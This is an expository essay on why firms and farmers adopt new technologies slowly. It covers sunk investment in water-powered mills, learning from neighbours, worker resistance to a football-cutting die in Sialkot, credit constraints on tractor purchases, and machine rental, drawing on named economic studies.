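A mill that opens in 1850 and expects to sell $5,000 of flour a year does better with water than with steam. Decades later, a new mill of the same size would choose steam, but the older one would still keep its water wheel. A new mill that buys an engine saves the price of a wheel, while the older mill has already paid for its wheel and would get nothing back by switching. A mill that opens with $3,000 of annual sales and grows to $5,500 also stays with water. Its owner would choose steam if starting again, but would not gain enough to replace the wheel.

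The median mill had annual sales of only about $2,500 in 1850, so most newcomers were small enough to prefer water. Some of them survived and grew, but their sunk investment in water then kept them from switching to steam. Hornbeck and colleagues call this "recurring lock-in". Their full model also includes random differences in costs and owners who expect steam to get cheaper. Starting with water can be the right choice even for owners who foresee that they may get stuck with it.

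In the model, about a third of the mills that would have chosen steam if starting afresh in 1850 were still using water. The proportion falls to a sixth once steam's price settles. It stays above zero because some small water mills keep growing past the size at which a new mill would choose steam.

Hornbeck and colleagues counted a mill as new if it had entirely new owners, but the census data do not show whether those owners built a wheel or bought a mill that already had one. They point out that such sales would make new and existing mills look more alike, so the true effect of starting without a wheel may be larger. But some of the apparent recurrence may then be the original investment passing from one owner to the next. The 2 percent survival figure is also for businesses, and more of the buildings may have lasted.

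### What held existing mills back

In the model, switching from water to steam costs $467, a little over two months' revenue for the median mill. About 93 percent of this, $433, is sunk investment, the price of the abandoned water equipment. The remaining $34 covers everything else, such as refitting the building.

That percentage is less certain than it looks, because Hornbeck and colleagues assumed that old water equipment had no resale value. The difference between new and existing mills helps to identify the total switching cost, but not how much of it was sunk. If an owner could have recovered half the price of the wheel and dam, only about 46 percent of the same total would have been sunk. The assumption is reasonable for dams and millponds, which could not be moved, but a neighbour might have bought some of the machinery.

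Local histories give some support to the idea that sunk investment kept mills on water power. In Pennsylvania, fires destroyed the Locke mill in Mifflin in 1857 and the Luckenbach mill in Bethlehem two decades later, and the owners installed steam when they rebuilt. A fire destroys the old equipment, so the owner no longer has that reason to stay with water. Most often, though, the histories describe mills that switched after outgrowing their stream or losing the right to use it.

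Many other mills switched when a son took over from his father. A water wheel is worth as much to a son as to his father, so sunk investment does not explain why these mills switched when they did. Some older owners may have been reluctant to change, or unable to manage a steam engine. Hornbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the cases suggest such obstacles, although their model barely allows for them.

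Skill gained from experience with water power doesn't seem to be another reason existing mills kept their wheels. If it were, young water mills should have improved faster than old ones, since they had more to learn, but the two grew at about the same rate. Mills that stayed with water also grew much more slowly than those that switched, though probably in part because growing mills were the ones that needed steam.

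In other industries, new firms may adopt first for reasons unrelated to sunk equipment. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) studied hard disk manufacturers between 1981 and 1998. Established firms introduced new products later than new firms did, partly because these products would take sales from their existing ones. This effect explained at least 51 percent of the delay. A miller had less reason to worry about losing sales this way, because steam and water mills sold the same flour.

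### How long the switching cost delayed steam

To estimate the delay, Hornbeck and colleagues simulated the spread of steam with different switching costs. Steam reaches 30 percent of mills in 1854 if water mills can switch freely and recover the full cost of their equipment, and in 1877 if switching is too expensive for any of them to do it. In both simulations, new mills can choose water or steam.

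The 23-year gap is longer than the delay caused by the estimated switching cost, because real mills could pay to switch. In a county with average waterpower, about 10 percent of mills used steam in 1850 and about 40 percent in 1880. A straight line between those figures reaches 30 percent at around 1870, so switching costs delayed that point by perhaps 15 years. *Gaining Steam* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version of the study, describes the delay as more than two decades, but its graph compares no switching costs with high ones.

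Places with poor waterpower had an advantage in moving to steam. In the simulations, a region with one standard deviation less waterpower reaches the average region's eventual share of steam mills 38 years sooner. Its mills begin with about 78 percent less revenue in 1830 but eventually catch up, partly because steam is more useful there and partly because fewer mills have already paid for water wheels.

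### When new firms speed up diffusion

New firms brought most of the steam engines into milling. In 1880, 84 percent of steam mills had opened since the previous census, and only 5 percent had switched from water during the decade. New mills also put pressure on existing ones. During the 1850s, new mills opened at a rate about a third higher in counties with less waterpower, and existing mills there were about a quarter less likely to survive.

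But new firms are usually small, so they spread a new technology quickly only if it suits small firms. Hornbeck and colleagues illustrated this with two hypothetical technologies, one with high fixed costs and low marginal costs, and the other with the reverse. Firms still bear the cost of abandoning old equipment, and the two technologies are equally attractive overall, so each ends up with half the firms.

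| New technology | Old technology | Time for the new one to reach 47 percent of firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High fixed cost, low marginal cost | Low fixed cost, high marginal cost | 16 years |
| Identical to the old one | Low fixed cost, high marginal cost | 3 years |
| Low fixed cost, high marginal cost | High fixed cost, low marginal cost | First year |

Small entrants keep choosing the old technology when the new one has high fixed costs, and some later find it too expensive to switch. If the new technology has low fixed costs, small entrants choose it from the start. Without switching costs, the new technology would reach its final share at once, whether its fixed costs were high or low. Long delays therefore require both high fixed costs and switching costs.

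These simulations measure adoption by counting firms. The low-fixed-cost technology spreads so quickly because it lets many small firms open. For a while more than half of all firms use it, but they could account for much less than half of production. In the simulations, the new technology also has its final cost from the start, whereas steam engines took decades to become cheap.

Hornbeck and colleagues suggest that heat pumps and renewable energy may face the same obstacles that steam power did, while cloud computing and large language models let small firms start without much fixed investment.

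### When private choices are too slow for society

Keeping a working water wheel may be the most profitable choice for a miller, but it can still be bad for other people. As more mills in a county used steam, local mechanics probably gained experience in installing and repairing engines, which helped the other steam mills. Economists call this kind of benefit to others a spillover, and a miller deciding whether to pay for an engine has no reason to count it.

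In the model, raising the share of mills using steam from zero to 100 percent makes each steam mill about 2.5 percent more productive. In a county with ten mills, when one mill switches to steam, every other steam mill therefore becomes about a quarter of a percent more productive. Though small, these gains lower prices for customers and make it worthwhile for more mills to open.

Hornbeck and colleagues inferred this spillover from the fast growth of milling in counties with little waterpower, rather than observing it directly. Between 1850 and 1880, mill revenue there grew by 0.55 more on a logarithmic scale than in average counties, while their model without the spillover predicts only 0.22. But anything else that helped those mills grow, such as the counties' faster population growth, could look like a spillover. Mill revenue per person appears to have grown faster too, but those estimates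 are imprecise.

Hornbeck and colleagues then simulated a government programme that buys old water equipment in 1850 from mills that switch to steam. The programme costs 1 percent of a year's mill output. The table shows its effects as percentages of that year's output, including future gains in today's money.

| Version of the model | Gain to customers | Gain to mills | Net gain after the cost |
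| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main version | 11.4% | 0.5% | 10.9% |
| Number of new mills held fixed | 1.9% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| No spillovers | −0.1% | 0.4% | −0.7% |

Without spillovers, the programme wastes money because it pays millers to scrap wheels that are still worth using, so sunk investment alone doesn't justify a subsidy. With spillovers, most of the gain comes from new mills that open in response. This effect is large partly because the model assumes that customers are very sensitive to price. In the model, a 1 percent fall in a county's milling prices raises the quantity sold by about 5.9 percent, which seems high for flour and lumber. If customers were less sensitive, fewer new mills would open and the gain would be smaller.

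The programme immediately doubles the share of mills using steam, but the increase disappears within 15 years. By then, many of the mills that switched have closed, and small new mills have bought water wheels.

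## Learning whether and how a technology pays

The millers in Hornbeck and colleagues' model know what a steam engine costs and how much it would save them, but real owners often have to find out. Some have never heard of a machine, some don't know whether it would pay on their own site, and some have one but run it badly. A farmer can learn from an advertisement that a new seed exists, but he needs a harvest to find out how it does on his own land, and he may need several to learn how much fertiliser to give it.

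### Adoption as contagion

One explanation of the logistic curve is that adoption spreads like an infection, because firms learn about a machine from those that already use it. If a share p of firms have the machine, each of the others has a chance of b · p of adopting it within a year. Those others make up 1 − p of all firms, so the share of adopters grows by b · p(1 − p) a year, which produces the logistic curve. With b = 0.3, adoption takes about 15 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of firms. A firm without the machine has a 3 percent chance of adopting it in a year when 10 percent of firms have it, and a 27 percent chance when 90 percent do.

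In 1961 the economist Edwin Mansfield applied this idea to 12 innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railways. All but one required investment in heavy equipment, as Stokey notes. In simplified form, Mansfield let the speed of diffusion be

b = z + απ − βS

where π is how profitable the innovation is compared with other investments, S is its cost relative to the size of the firm, and z varies by industry. He found that more profitable innovations spread faster and that those requiring a larger investment spread more slowly. Even the successful ones took a long time. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, cite his finding that it took more than ten years for half of the major American iron and steel firms to adopt by-product coke ovens, although all of them eventually did.

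Twelve innovations is a small sample for estimating several effects. The result for investment size also has possible explanations other than contagion, since an expensive machine is riskier to buy and harder to finance.

The S-curve is not evidence of contagion, because David's threshold model also produces one. In the earlier example with γ = 3, a threshold that falls by 10 percent a year also gives b = 0.3. However, giving every farmer full and convincing information on the first day would make adoption almost immediate in the contagion model but would not speed it up in David's.

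Evidence about who knows whom is helpful but can mislead. In the 1950s, a well-known study of doctors reported that a new antibiotic had spread through their social networks. Van den Bulte and Lilien later argued that the networks' effect disappears after accounting for the drug's marketing (cited in Conley and Udry 2008, *Learning About a New Technology*).

### Waiting for the neighbours to try it

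During the Green Revolution, Indian farmers could buy new high-yielding varieties of seed. *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 1995) used repeated surveys of a nationally representative sample of rural households to study how experience affected farmers' profits and their decisions to plant the seed. Not knowing how to manage the new varieties was a significant barrier to adoption, but it shrank as farmers gained experience. Farmers' profits rose with their neighbours' experience as well as their own.

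When farmers can learn from their neighbours, each has a reason to let someone else try a new technology first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trying a new seed costs a farmer $30 in lost income, and that knowing the result is worth $20 in later profits to each of ten farmers in a village. The village would gain $170 from a single trial, but no farmer would run one for his own benefit. If the result were worth $50 to each, any farmer would run the trial if no one else would, but he would gain more by waiting a season and learning from a neighbour's trial. Foster and Rosenzweig found that farmers did not fully count the village's gains from learning when deciding whether to adopt.

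Foster and Rosenzweig had to use village averages to measure what a farmer could learn from others, so they could not observe who learned from whom. Conley and Udry collected that information in southern Ghana, where farmers were moving from maize and cassava to pineapples for export to Europe. In the three villages they studied, the share of farmers growing pineapple rose from under 10 percent in 1990 to more than 46 percent in 1997.

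### Pineapples in Ghana

The growers disagreed about how much fertiliser a pineapple plant needed. Experimenting was slow and expensive because each trial took an entire plot and about a year. A farmer could not try different amounts on the same plot, because exporters had to harvest the whole plot on one day and its plants therefore had to ripen together.

Conley and Udry surveyed 180 households every six weeks for two years. They asked each farmer whether he had ever gone for advice to any of seven others picked at random from his village. They then looked for surprises, meaning harvests that earned more or less than usual for nearby plots with similar fertiliser use. If farmers learn from one another, a surprise on one farm should affect what that farmer's contacts do next.

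Farmers' fertiliser use changed with their contacts' results. The typical chance that a farmer would start or stop using fertiliser between plantings was 13 percent. It rose to about 72 percent after a moderately large increase (one standard deviation) in bad news from contacts who had made the same choice. When contacts did surprisingly well with more fertiliser than he used, he tended to use more, and when they did well with less, he tended to use less. New growers responded strongly to this news, but there was no sign that experienced growers did.

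The main difficulty is that neighbours share weather, pests and soil, so they may change their methods together without learning from each other. Conley and Udry therefore controlled for what farmers on nearby plots were doing. They also repeated the analysis for maize and cassava, which the villagers had grown together for decades and had little left to learn about. With these crops, farmers did not respond to their contacts' results. But when they replaced contacts with farmers who lived nearby, Conley and Udry found a large apparent effect, equal to about a third of average labour use. A researcher who knew only where the farmers lived would have mistaken shared growing conditions for learning.

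Learning from a few harvests also led some farmers to use less fertiliser when they probably needed more. Conley and Udry believe nearly all the growers were using too little, partly because almost everyone was using some when the researchers returned years later. About a quarter of the farmers used more after seeing higher use succeed, and their profits grew by an average of 122 cedis a plant. About as many used less after seeing a neighbour do well with little, and their profits grew by only 62 cedis a plant.

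Conley and Udry's main results come from 107 changes in fertiliser use by 47 farmers who already grew pineapple. These results show how growers learned to use the new technology, but provide little evidence on why other farmers had not adopted it. Too few farmers started growing pineapple during the survey to test the reasons.

### Inventing the cotton mill

Factory owners can also buy a machine long before anyone knows how best to use it. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) studies mechanised cotton spinning in France. By 1806 people throughout the country knew of the new machines, and several French firms made them. But women had traditionally spun cotton at home, so the owners of the first mills had no established way to lay out a spinning factory or manage its workers.

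French and British mill owners were both still experimenting with how to build and run a cotton mill, so France had no finished British design to copy. A mill had to carry power to every floor, move cotton smoothly between machines and withstand constant vibration. It also needed plenty of light, but cotton dust burned easily. Paying workers by the piece had suited home spinning, but in a mill the production line set the pace, so owners tried several other ways to pay them.

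Juhász and colleagues compared government surveys from around 1800 with the French manufacturing census of the 1840s. In 1806, a spinning mill at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 8.7 times as much per worker, by value, as one at the 10th percentile. By the 1840s the ratio had fallen to 3.2, because output per worker had nearly quadrupled at the 10th percentile but risen by only about 40 percent at the 90th.

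The bottom of the productivity distribution rose mainly because unproductive mills closed and more productive ones opened. Juhász and colleagues compared spinning with metalworking and papermaking, which also adopted new machines in this period but had operated in factories for centuries.

| Industry and first survey | Rise in output per worker by the 1840s | Plants that survived | Single-plant locations still in the same industry |
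| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotton spinning, 1806 | about 130% | 5% | 13% |
| Metalworking, 1811 | about 100% | 38% | 53% |
| Papermaking, 1794 | about 40% | 12% | 25% |

The growth figures here are larger than the paper's 82, 68 and 33 percent because those are changes on a logarithmic scale. In metalworking and papermaking, good and bad plants improved by broadly similar proportions.

Building plans suggest that the spinners were learning how to design a mill. Among 58 French mills with known dimensions and founding dates, those built before 1820 ranged from long and narrow to square, and the tallest had seven storeys. Later mills were much more alike, typically with about three storeys and a length about twice their width. An owner could retrain workers who used a machine badly, but a badly shaped building was expensive to fix. This may be why so many early mills closed and why later spinners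 did not reuse the buildings.

In 1806, newer mills were substantially more productive than older ones, even when Juhász and colleagues allowed for the type of machine. This also suggests that running the machines was not the hard part, because the older mills had more practice at it. Mills near a highly productive one also did better, but by the 1840s, when good designs were common knowledge, that advantage had shrunk to less than a fifth of its earlier size.

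These patterns could have other causes, such as Napoleon's blockade of British trade, which affected some regions more than others. The main result is weaker when mills are compared only within the same region, but productivity still grew almost twice as fast at the bottom of the range as at the top, compared with four times as fast in the country as a whole. The evidence on buildings, ages and closures makes a good case that owners were learning to organise a mill. Those who built later got much of the benefit of this learning, which gave cautious investors another reason to wait.

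### Consultants in Indian textile plants

Spinners in the 1800s could not look up the best way to run a mill. Two centuries later, many large Indian textile firms did not use management methods that were standard elsewhere. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared them with others. Productivity at the plants that received consulting rose 17 percent in the first year, and within three years the firms that received help had opened more plants.

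According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the trial, quality defects fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth. Annual profits rose by about $325,000. The consultants said they would normally have charged around $250,000, so a firm paying full price would have recovered the fee in about nine months.

Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms had not already adopted these methods mainly because they lacked information. *Does Management Matter?*, NBER's summary of the study, says the firms were often unaware that the methods existed or how much they could help. Competition had not driven out the badly managed firms, apparently because better-run ones lacked the managers to expand.

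But information alone had limited effects. The comparison plants received a diagnosis of their problems but no help fixing them, and they typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily meetings about quality. The experiment is strong evidence that the methods were profitable. It is weaker evidence about why firms had not used them, because the consultants who stayed on supplied practical skill, extra labour and regular pressure to change, as well as information.

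### A better way to cut footballs

Atkin and colleagues tested a much simpler technology. Factories in Sialkot, Pakistan, make about 30 million footballs a year, most with a standard design of 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels. A worker called a cutter places a metal die on a sheet of artificial leather, and a press pushes the die through. Cutting hexagons wastes only about 8 percent of the sheet because they fit together without gaps. Pentagons leave gaps, and even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24 percent.

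The researchers first paid a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement, but the consultant found none. Then one of them, Eric Verhoogen, noticed a different arrangement of pentagons in an online video of a Chinese factory. He and an architect, Annalisa Guzzini, designed a die that cut about 272 pentagons from each sheet, up from about 250. They later learned that mathematicians already knew the pattern and that Wikipedia's article on pentagons showed it.

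For a typical firm, the die cut the material cost of each pentagon by 6.76 percent. Pentagons account for about a third of the material in a ball, and material for about 45 percent of the ball's cost, so the total saving was

0.0676 × 0.33 × 0.45 ≈ 1 percent

That is worth having in an industry with average profit margins of 8 percent. The median firm would save about $413 a month and have to change little else in the factory. It would recover all its costs in 43 days, or in 22 if it got the die free.

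In May 2012, Atkin and colleagues gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, $300 in cash to 18, and nothing to 79. They expected rapid adoption and planned to study how the idea spread to the other firms. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used the die to make more than 1,000 balls. One of the 79 firms given nothing had also adopted it and bought 40 dies.

Owners who weren't using the die most often told the researchers that their workers resisted it. More than 90 percent of the firms paid cutters purely by the piece, so cutters gained nothing from saving material, and the new die slowed them down, at least at first. Suppose pentagons are a third of a cutter's work and take twice as long with the new die. He then needs a third more time to earn the same money, so his hourly pay falls by a quarter. The slowdown seems to have been small after some practice, but cutters could not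 know that in advance. Some told their employers that the die did not work well. The firm that bought 40 dies paid its cutters a monthly salary and a bonus.

The owners could easily have afforded to compensate the cutters, whose wages were less than half a percent of the cost of a ball. Even if cutting pentagons took twice as long, paying for all the extra time would have used only about 0.15 percentage points of the 1 percent saving.

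### Paying the workers who lost by it

In September 2013, Atkin and colleagues ran a second experiment with the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They reminded all the owners of its benefits. In 15 randomly chosen firms, they also explained the pay problem to the owner and offered a bonus to one cutter ($150) and one printer ($120), about a month's earnings each. To get the bonus, the workers had to show the owner they could use the die well.

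Each group included 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Among those offered the bonus, eight accepted and five adopted the die within six months. None of those sent only the reminder adopted it in that time, though one did in the next six months. If the bonus had made no difference, the chance that all five early adopters would be in the group offered it was about 2 percent.

The bonus probably did not work simply by reducing the cost of adoption. The two payments together came to less than the median firm would save in a month, and a $270 subsidy was unlikely to persuade owners who had turned down savings of that size for more than a year. Forgetfulness is not a good explanation either, because the reminder alone did not work. However, the firms offered the bonus also got an extra explanation of the pay problem, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that explanation from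 the effect of the money.

Owners could have changed the pay system themselves. Atkin and colleagues suggest that they either did not think of it or expected the trouble to outweigh a saving of 1 percent. Owners might try harder for a larger gain, although workers would also resist harder if they had more to lose. Eight of the 13 firms that were offered the bonus had not adopted the technology after six months, so the conflict over pay was probably not the only obstacle.

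The Sialkot cutters resisted the die because they would do extra work while the owner kept the savings. Historians usually describe workers resisting machines that threaten to replace them, but the die would if anything have slightly increased the need for cutters. The cutters were also the people best placed to judge the die, so an owner who relied on their advice might not learn that a tool already in his factory was profitable.

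### When information helps

Publicity can speed adoption when people have not heard of a technology, and lack of awareness seems to have been part of the problem in the Indian textile firms. Publicity could have done little for French spinners, who knew about the machines, or for football makers who had been given the die. Conley and Udry mention an experiment in western Kenya by Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, in which information from neighbours, and even a farmer's own experience, had very little effect on decisions about fertiliser.

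When people doubt that a technology will be profitable locally, they need to see similar users try it. Each farmer has an incentive to wait for someone else to go first, since the whole village can learn from the result. Paying one farmer to go first could overcome this. How widely the result spreads depends on whom that farmer talks to. In Ghana, growers responded to news from others about as wealthy as themselves, but there was no clear evidence that they responded to news from richer or poorer ones.

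Learning to run a technology well takes longer, because someone has to work out how before anyone can teach it to others. British cotton spinners began to write manuals of good practice only in the 1830s, some sixty years after the first spinning machines. How fast people learn depends on how long each trial takes and how much a mistake costs. A pineapple grower could correct his fertiliser use at the next planting, but a spinner who had built a bad mill might never be able to build another.

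## Financing the purchase

A farmer may know that a machine would pay for itself, and know how to run it, but still not buy it, because the price is due at once and the savings arrive over several years. A lender can lend the money, but usually wants a deposit, collateral to sell if the farmer stops paying, and repayment within a few years. The farmer then has to make the payments even in years when the farm earns little.

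### A profitable machine that leaves its buyer short of cash

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tractor costs $1,000, lasts eight years and saves a farmer $200 at the end of each year. At 6 percent interest, those savings are worth $1,242 today, so the farmer gains $242 by buying the tractor. The farmer pays a $300 deposit and borrows the other $700 at 6 percent. The table shows how much cash the tractor brings in or uses up with a two-year loan and with an eight-year loan.

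| | Two-year loan | Eight-year loan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deposit today | −$300 | −$300 |
| End of year 1 | −$182 | +$87 |
| End of year 2 | −$182 | +$87 |
| End of each year from 3 to 8 | +$200 | +$87 |
| Gain in today's money | $242 | $242 |

The tractor is equally profitable either way. But with the two-year loan, the farmer has to cover $664 from other income before the tractor leaves him any spare cash. If he can't borrow and can save $100 a year at 6 percent, he will need a little over eight years to save the full price.

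Even a farmer who can get the two-year loan may be right to refuse it. If crop prices collapse in the first two years, he could miss a payment, and if he has pledged his land, he could lose the farm. If he has $6,000 of his own money in the land, a 5 percent chance of losing it costs him $300 on average, more than his total gain from the tractor. A farmer who strongly dislikes risk would refuse even if the chance of losing the land were much lower.

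### Corn Belt tractors and the New Deal

Sally Clarke made the best-known case that finance delayed the tractor. She estimated that only about half the Corn Belt farms large enough for a tractor had one in 1929. In *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*, Clarke (1991) reports that the share of farmers who owned a tractor rose from 25 to 40 percent during the Depression, when they might have been expected to stop buying machinery.

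*The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s* (Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen, 2005) summarises Clarke's argument that poor loan terms and the risk of running out of cash deterred many farmers from buying tractors. Horses ate feed that the farmer grew himself, while a farmer with a tractor needed cash for fuel and often for loan payments. If the price of corn fell, a farmer with horses could keep working, but one with a tractor might run out of money.

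The federal government changed both conditions in 1933. The Farm Credit Administration expanded federal lending to farmers. The Commodity Credit Corporation lent farmers a fixed amount per bushel against their stored crops. If the market price fell below that amount, farmers could hand over the crop instead of repaying, so the loan rate acted as a minimum price. The Agricultural Adjustment Administration (AAA) paid farmers to plant less.

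Farm loan terms improved after the 1920s, according to *"Innovation" in U.S. Agriculture* (Clarke 1992). In the 1920s, farmers paid about 6 percent interest, and only one farm loan in 12 ran for more than ten years. In the 1930s, the Federal Land Banks refinanced thousands of farmers' loans at 3.5 to 4 percent over 30 to 40 years. Banks and insurance companies had to offer better terms to compete, and after the Second World War half of new mortgages ran for more than ten years.

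A cheaper mortgage on the land could help pay for a tractor. Suppose the farmer in the example also owes $5,000 on his land and is repaying it over ten years at 6 percent. Refinancing the debt over 30 years at 4 percent would cut his yearly payment from $679 to $289. The $390 he saves each year would cover the tractor's deposit and then the shortfall in each of the next two years. If a minimum crop price also cut his chance of losing the farm from 5 percent to 1 percent, the average cost of that risk would fall from $300 to $60, and the tractor would be worth buying.

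### How much of the gap was due to finance?

Clarke's estimate of the gap depends on how useful a tractor was to a Corn Belt farmer. According to Fishback and colleagues, she thought the threshold farm size changed little in the 1930s. The economist William White replied that she had underestimated how much tractors improved, and that they suited many more farms by the end of the decade. Manuelli and Seshadri went further. In their model no farmer needs a loan, and better tractors and changing wages are enough to explain the delay.

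For the Corn Belt, the argument about tractor quality is stronger than the one about wages. Farm wages fell in the early 1930s, which should have discouraged farmers from buying tractors. But the Farmall was still new in 1929, so many corn farmers without a tractor may have been waiting to see whether the design worked. Better tractors and better credit then spread through the region in the same decade, so their effects are hard to separate.

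Fishback and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of New Deal money by comparing 3,018 counties. In a simple comparison, tractor numbers grew no faster in counties that received more farm loans, and grew more slowly in those with larger AAA payments. But much of this money went to struggling areas, where farmers would probably have bought fewer tractors anyway. The researchers therefore used only the differences in aid that they could trace to other causes, such as a county's location within its state and its congressman's seat on a House committee.

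On this basis, loans had a large effect. A county that received $76 more in loans per farm resident, a fairly typical difference, would have had about 40 percent more tractors by 1939. Spending on public works and relief also increased tractor numbers, probably by keeping workers in the area for the harvest. The effect of AAA payments was smaller and statistically uncertain. Farmers could grow horse feed on the land they took out of cash crops, which made horses cheaper to keep.

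The estimated effect of loans is fragile. The factors used to isolate it predict lending only weakly, and the estimate nearly doubles when Fishback and colleagues control for farm size and tenancy. A county's location could also affect tractor use in ways that their controls for soil, weather and crops don't capture. The evidence makes credit a plausible cause of some of the delay, but it doesn't support Clarke's figure of one missing buyer for every owner.

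### Lack of cash or fear of a bad harvest

Historical records rarely show whether a farmer couldn't get a loan or was afraid to take one. *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints* (Karlan, Osei and colleagues, 2014) tested the two explanations in northern Ghana. Farmers there most often gave lack of capital as their reason for not investing more.

If a shortage of cash was the main obstacle, cash grants should have raised farmers' investment. Free insurance should have lowered it slightly, since it gave them no money for planting and reduced their need to save for the future. If risk was the main obstacle, insurance should have raised investment and cash should have made little difference.

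In the first year, the researchers randomly divided 502 maize-farming households into four groups: 117 received cash, 135 received insurance, 95 received both and 155 received neither. The cash averaged $420 per household, and the insurance paid out if a local gauge recorded too many wet or dry days. In the second year, they gave cash to other households and sold insurance at randomly chosen prices. The table combines the two years.

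| | Average without cash or insurance | Effect of insurance alone | Effect of cash alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total farm spending, including family labour | $2,058 | +$266 | +$2 |
| Land preparation, mostly tractor hire | $189 | +$26 | +$15 |
| Fertiliser and other chemicals | $158 | +$38 | +$56 |
| Acres farmed | 5.9 | +1.0 | +0.1 |

Insured farmers expanded without being given any money at planting time, which suggests that fear of a bad season had held them back more than lack of cash. The only statistically significant effect of cash in the table was an increase in spending on chemicals. The estimate of its effect on total spending is too imprecise to rule out an increase or decrease of nearly $300.

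The extra investment did not clearly raise profits. With insurance alone, the harvest was worth about $104 more, which was less than the extra spending, and the increase was statistically uncertain. The trial is also weak evidence about buying machines, because farmers can add fertiliser or tractor hire in small amounts, but $420 will not buy a tractor. It does show that farmers can name lack of capital as their main problem and still respond more to insurance than to cash.

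Insurance is not an easy solution either. When the price equalled the average payout, 40 to 50 percent of farmers bought it. Those who had been insured in a good year, and so had received nothing, were less likely to buy it again.

### Credit and automation in firms

Recent studies of firms also find that credit affects investment in equipment. Garcia-Posada (2018) found that firms short of credit invested much less in fixed assets but did not significantly reduce employment or working capital. *The Limits of Lending*, by Bircan and De Haas, compared parts of Russia whose history had left them with more or less developed credit markets. Firms borrowed more and adopted more new products and technologies where credit markets were deeper. *Financial constraints and the cyclical pattern of digitalization in manufacturing firms* (Añon Higón, Máñez and colleagues, 2025) found that lack of finance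 held back digital technology mainly in small and medium-sized firms.

The machine may be the easiest part of an automation project to finance, because a bank can resell a robot but not a retrained workforce. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, and programming it and training staff cost another $60,000. If a bank lends 80 percent of the robot's price and nothing for the rest, the firm must find $80,000, half the cost of the project. The complementary investment that delays so many technologies is therefore also hard to borrow for.

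In *Automation Under Constraints*, Ayyagari, Maksimovic and colleagues use this difference to explain how American firms reacted when a weaker yen made Japanese robots cheaper between 2012 and 2015. Firms that were short of finance responded about twice as strongly as others to changes in exchange rates and interest rates.

Automation can make it easier for a firm to borrow, so a link between the two does not always mean that credit came first. *Labor-Replacing Automation and Finance* found that Chinese firms borrowed more, and at lower cost, after adopting robots. It suggests that robots make a firm less vulnerable to rising wages, and so a safer borrower. Subsidies can help the firms that need them least. Ma (2024) found that after Chinese cities introduced robot subsidies, 14 percent fewer new manufacturing firms opened, while turnover at larger industrial firms rose. Ma attributes this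 partly to unequal access to finance.

In other cases, finance was a minor obstacle. AT&T could raise all the money it needed and still took decades to automate its exchanges. Football makers in Sialkot did not use a die that researchers had given them for free. *Robots and Firm Investment* (Benmelech and Zator) found that robots made up less than 0.3 percent of spending on equipment, and that firms adopted them in response to a shortage of workers. A general lack of credit is unlikely to explain such a small share, because firms could finance all their other equipment.

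### Paying for use

Renting a machine turns its fixed cost into a running cost. The customer needs no deposit and pays only for the work done. If the customer stops paying, the owner can take the machine elsewhere. A farm too small to justify buying a tractor may still gain by hiring one, as with the reaper.

Someone still has to finance the machine. Suppose a contractor bought the $1,000 tractor in the example and hired it out to four small farms for $45 a year each, collecting $180 a year. With the two-year loan, he would be even shorter of cash than the original farmer. A large hire company is better placed, because it can borrow against many machines and a bad harvest in one district won't ruin it. Cloud computing works similarly, with the supplier financing the data centres.

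In *Mechanizing Agriculture*, Caunedo and Kala (2021) tested cheaper machine rental with about 7,100 farmers in 190 villages in Karnataka, India. The median farm had 2 acres, far too little to justify owning a tractor. Randomly chosen farmers received vouchers for about two or three hours of rental, depending on farm size. Some received half the value in cash instead.

In the comparison group, 11 percent of farmers rented from the hire centres that accepted the vouchers. Being offered a voucher raised that share by about 30 percentage points. Total machine use rose by about 1.4 hours an acre, so farmers were not just switching from other suppliers. Farmers who received half in cash increased their total machine use by about as much as those who received only vouchers.

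This trial is better evidence about price than about credit. More than 90 percent of farmers in the comparison group already rented some equipment, so most could pay for at least some machine work. No group received cash alone, and a smaller discount may have been enough to persuade the farmers who received half in cash. Large firms also respond to price. ITIF (2026), a think tank that opposes robot taxes, reports that robot installations fell in affected South Korean industries after the government cut large firms' tax credit for automation from 7 to 3 percent.

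The vouchers were valid for any machine at the hire centres, but farmers used the extra hours only to prepare their land. About 99 percent did all the later work without machines. Even so, farmers hired women for 4.4 fewer days per acre, with most of the drop coming after land preparation, probably because deeper ploughing left fewer weeds. Family members also worked less on the farm, and household income from other work rose by 3.6 percent.

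Hiring a machine does not change what it can do, and one may not be available when every farm needs it in the same week. Someone nearby must also be able to repair it. In *Mechanizing Africa's farms won't work unless we do it differently*, Beth Bechdol, deputy head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, writes that many large tractors shipped to African farms stood idle because farmers could not get spare parts or because maintenance cost more than the farms earned.

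## Industrial robots and computer-guided farm machines

Tractors, cotton pickers and electric motors came into use before computers could control them. Industrial robots spread no faster than these machines, even though an owner can give a robot a new job by changing its program. Industrial robots are reprogrammable arms that move along at least three axes and do jobs such as welding, painting and assembly. General Motors put the first one to work in New Jersey in 1961, and nearly sixty years later fewer than one in ten American manufacturers used robots.

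### Robots in Japan and the United States

Edwin Mansfield, who had explained diffusion as a kind of contagion in 1961, later measured how quickly robots spread. *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (Mansfield 1988) reports that it took an average of 8 years in Japan and 12 in the United States for half the major potential users in an industry to introduce robots. The time varied widely by industry, from 2 to 15 years in Japan and from 1 to 20 in the United States. By-product coke ovens had taken more than ten years to reach half of the big steel firms, so American firms were not clearly faster with robots.

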